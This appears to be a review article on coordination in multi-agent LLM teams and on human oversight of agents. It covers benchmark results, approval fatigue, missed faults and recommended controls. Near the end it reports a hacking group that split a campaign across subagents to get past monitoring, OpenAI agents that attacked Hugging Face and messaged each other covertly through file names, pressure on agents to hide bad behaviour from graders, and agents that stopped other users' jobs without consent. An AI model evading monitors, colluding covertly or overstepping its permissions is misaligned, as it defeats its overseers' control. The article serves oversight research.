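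At the clinic, GPT-5.6 Terra's team did about as well as its coordinator (89.6% against 89.9%) when each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call. When the facts arrived over several calls, the team fell to 44.9% and the coordinator to 70.2%. Agents also failed to use what they knew. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed when facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Anthropic found a related weakness in groups of four agents that had to pool their knowledge to choose between two options. Most models' groups chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time.

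### What written priorities add

No person intervened during the runs in *Worse Together*. People provided instructions and rules beforehand, and Paliskara and colleagues measured the effects of several of these.

For the token budget, the researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. They instructed it to put the budget where it would do the most good, avoid an even split and commit to a plan within 15 minutes. Every version of the lead improved the team's score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points, whether the lead alone could change jobs or could only give advice. With a further instruction to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator.

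The software release shows that a lead is not enough. These are the results, as percentages of the best feasible plan, for the hardest scenario, in which four repairs competed for one test machine:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team that knows the release manager's priorities | 97 | 67 |
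| Team and lead that both know the priorities | 45 | 67 |
| The same, and the lead drops the last repair at once | 95 | 96 |

Most of the rows with priorities are based on only five runs, and the coordinator never saw the priorities, so its score is not a fair benchmark for those rows. Still, the gains are large. The machine could not test all four repairs in time, so one developer had to lose out. No developer's agent had a reason to volunteer, and a lead without a firm rule added discussion without settling who it would be.

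At the clinic, every agent received three instructions: insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, act on facts heard from another caller, and book before ending the call. These alone raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above their coordinators, which ran without the instructions.

Group orders needed a software change. In at least 94% of completed team orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders. With no changes, Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns and Sonnet 5 in 30.3%, because outcomes vary between runs. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference (47.4% and 29.4%). Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rates to 73.1% and 62.3%.

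A lead helped greatly with the token budget but not with group orders, so a designer has to find out why a team fails before choosing a remedy. That takes a lot of compute, since running each of the 74 benchmark scenarios just once with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens.

### Eighty agents and a bad game

Hierarchy also did little to help when Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Some swarms were asked only to form teams and cooperate. Others had prescribed teams, such as programmers, art directors and play testers, and others had a chief executive agent that assigned the work. All three setups produced bad games that ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

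Newer models handled the joint work better. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, respectively, but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while working on shared files. The games were still poor, so coordination was not the only problem.

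Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games and concludes that they need significant human direction. Poor taste would explain why a lead helped with the token budget but a chief executive did not help here. The lead's brief included a usable test of a good plan, while the chief executive probably had no better idea of what makes a good game than the other agents did. Anthropic did not report testing a swarm with a person in charge, so the experiment does not show how much human direction would improve the result.

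Agents needed less direction when they could check their own success. In another experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, reviewed each other's findings and submitted them to an arbiter agent. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 new flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the assigned sections, and within those sections the two methods were about equally efficient.

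### How often do people step in?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers its coding tool, Claude Code. New users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had largely switched from approving each step to stopping the agent when something went wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

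People supervise agents more closely in other deployments. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and others of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate results. But when Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, looked at 268 changes that agents had made to significant code repositories in July and August 2026, it found that no person had reviewed 54.5% of them, although the sample is small.

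Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. Measuring how often they notice a dangerous command would be a better test.

### What do people miss?

In an Anthropic test with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

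Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, and 110 commands would still have got through. These figures come from a company explaining why it made the automated check its default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But the decline over a session fits what other researchers call approval fatigue.

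People also miss errors when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the supplied tests. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the faults, and beginners fixed 16.7%. Seeing a failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

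Better displays may help less than designers hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the old interface.

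Some of this comes from sensible shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. This shortcut saves time but misses the kind of fault that Dissanayake and colleagues planted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people who hand over a task lose practice at it and may, over time, become less able to spot mistakes in it.

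### Too many actions and too many agents

Even a perfectly attentive person could not approve everything a large team does. At ten seconds a step, approving all 4,000 steps of one run by Kimi's swarm would take 11 hours. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that a failure can spread through a team faster than anyone can intervene.

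Agents also waste people's limited attention. The models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked an unnecessary question on 82% to 93% of clear requests. Systems of similar accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

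More reviewers would still miss failures that are visible only across several transcripts. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses a hacking group that used Claude for espionage. The group got past Anthropic's monitoring by splitting its campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate subagents, so anyone reading one subagent's transcript would have found little to object to.

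In another incident, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They exchanged messages through file names in a compromised internal system, and one agent cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared this makeshift message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. The incident shows that agents can coordinate through a channel that wasn't designed for messages and that nobody is reading. It does not show that monitoring would have failed, because OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the evaluation.

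The problem is harder when the agents belong to different companies. A company can see everything its own agents do and still miss a pattern that also involves other companies' agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this a population-scale monitoring gap. The pricing agents that matched one another to the penny would be an example if each worked for a different shop.

### What do reviewers recommend?

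Reid and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent misunderstandings between agents, so that people have fewer to catch. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. They recommend:

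- a form with required fields for each handover, so that an empty "departure airport" stops the booking
- an explicit role for each agent at each stage
- an instruction to ask for missing information instead of guessing
- a log of what each agent inferred from a message, as well as the message itself.

The log would make it easier to trace a failure to its source. But the advice to ask questions could overload people if every question went to them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes sending an agent's questions to the orchestrator, which decides whether to involve a person. Certain actions would always need approval, and the orchestrator would also bring in a person when costs or behaviour across the whole team looked unusual.

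The timing of an approval also matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and that asking after an irreversible action only notifies the person. Together with Anthropic's figures, this suggests that people could review plans, which they seem to examine with some care, and approve the few irreversible actions, while software checks the routine commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

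Automated checks have their own weaknesses. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family. Using another model to grade behaviour during training is only a partial solution, because agents are under pressure to hide bad behaviour from the grader if it still earns a high reward.

To keep people alert, Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotating the people who supervise. For failures that cross company boundaries, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes requiring participants to share incident reports with each other.

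Most of this advice rests on expert judgement and experience in other fields. Reid and colleagues offer their measures as options. They found in mid-2026 that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. The rule that agents must read their messages before ordering is one of the few safeguards with a measured effect on teams.

### A stopgap or a permanent job?

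The case that human oversight is temporary is strong for some tasks. In Anthropic's test, software already catches more dangerous commands than people do. LEAD-RL's judge reads subagents' reports, and newer models merge their own code. The three instructions that rescued the clinic teams were general rules that someone has to write only once, and future models might follow them without being told.

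The main argument on the other side is that people have to say what the team is for. The release manager's order reflected how each delay would affect the people who depended on the release, and the team's results changed greatly once the agents received it. Choosing that order also meant choosing which developer would lose. A more capable model could estimate the consequences but would still need someone with the authority to rank them.

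People also cannot always say in advance what they want. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users often changed their idea of a correct answer as the agent worked. One participant noticed an error in a list of recipes and decided it was acceptable. The researchers therefore expect human review to remain important even as models improve. A model could learn to predict many such judgements, but people would still have to make some of them, to give it examples to learn from and to check its predictions.

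Setting the objective takes far less attention than approving every command, so people can hand over much of the approval work and still set the objective. The token budget shows why setting the objective is hard to hand over. Agents that stopped other users' jobs without asking usually raised the total value of the work. Whether the night was a success depends on what the researchers had agreed to, but the score did not account for whether they had consented.
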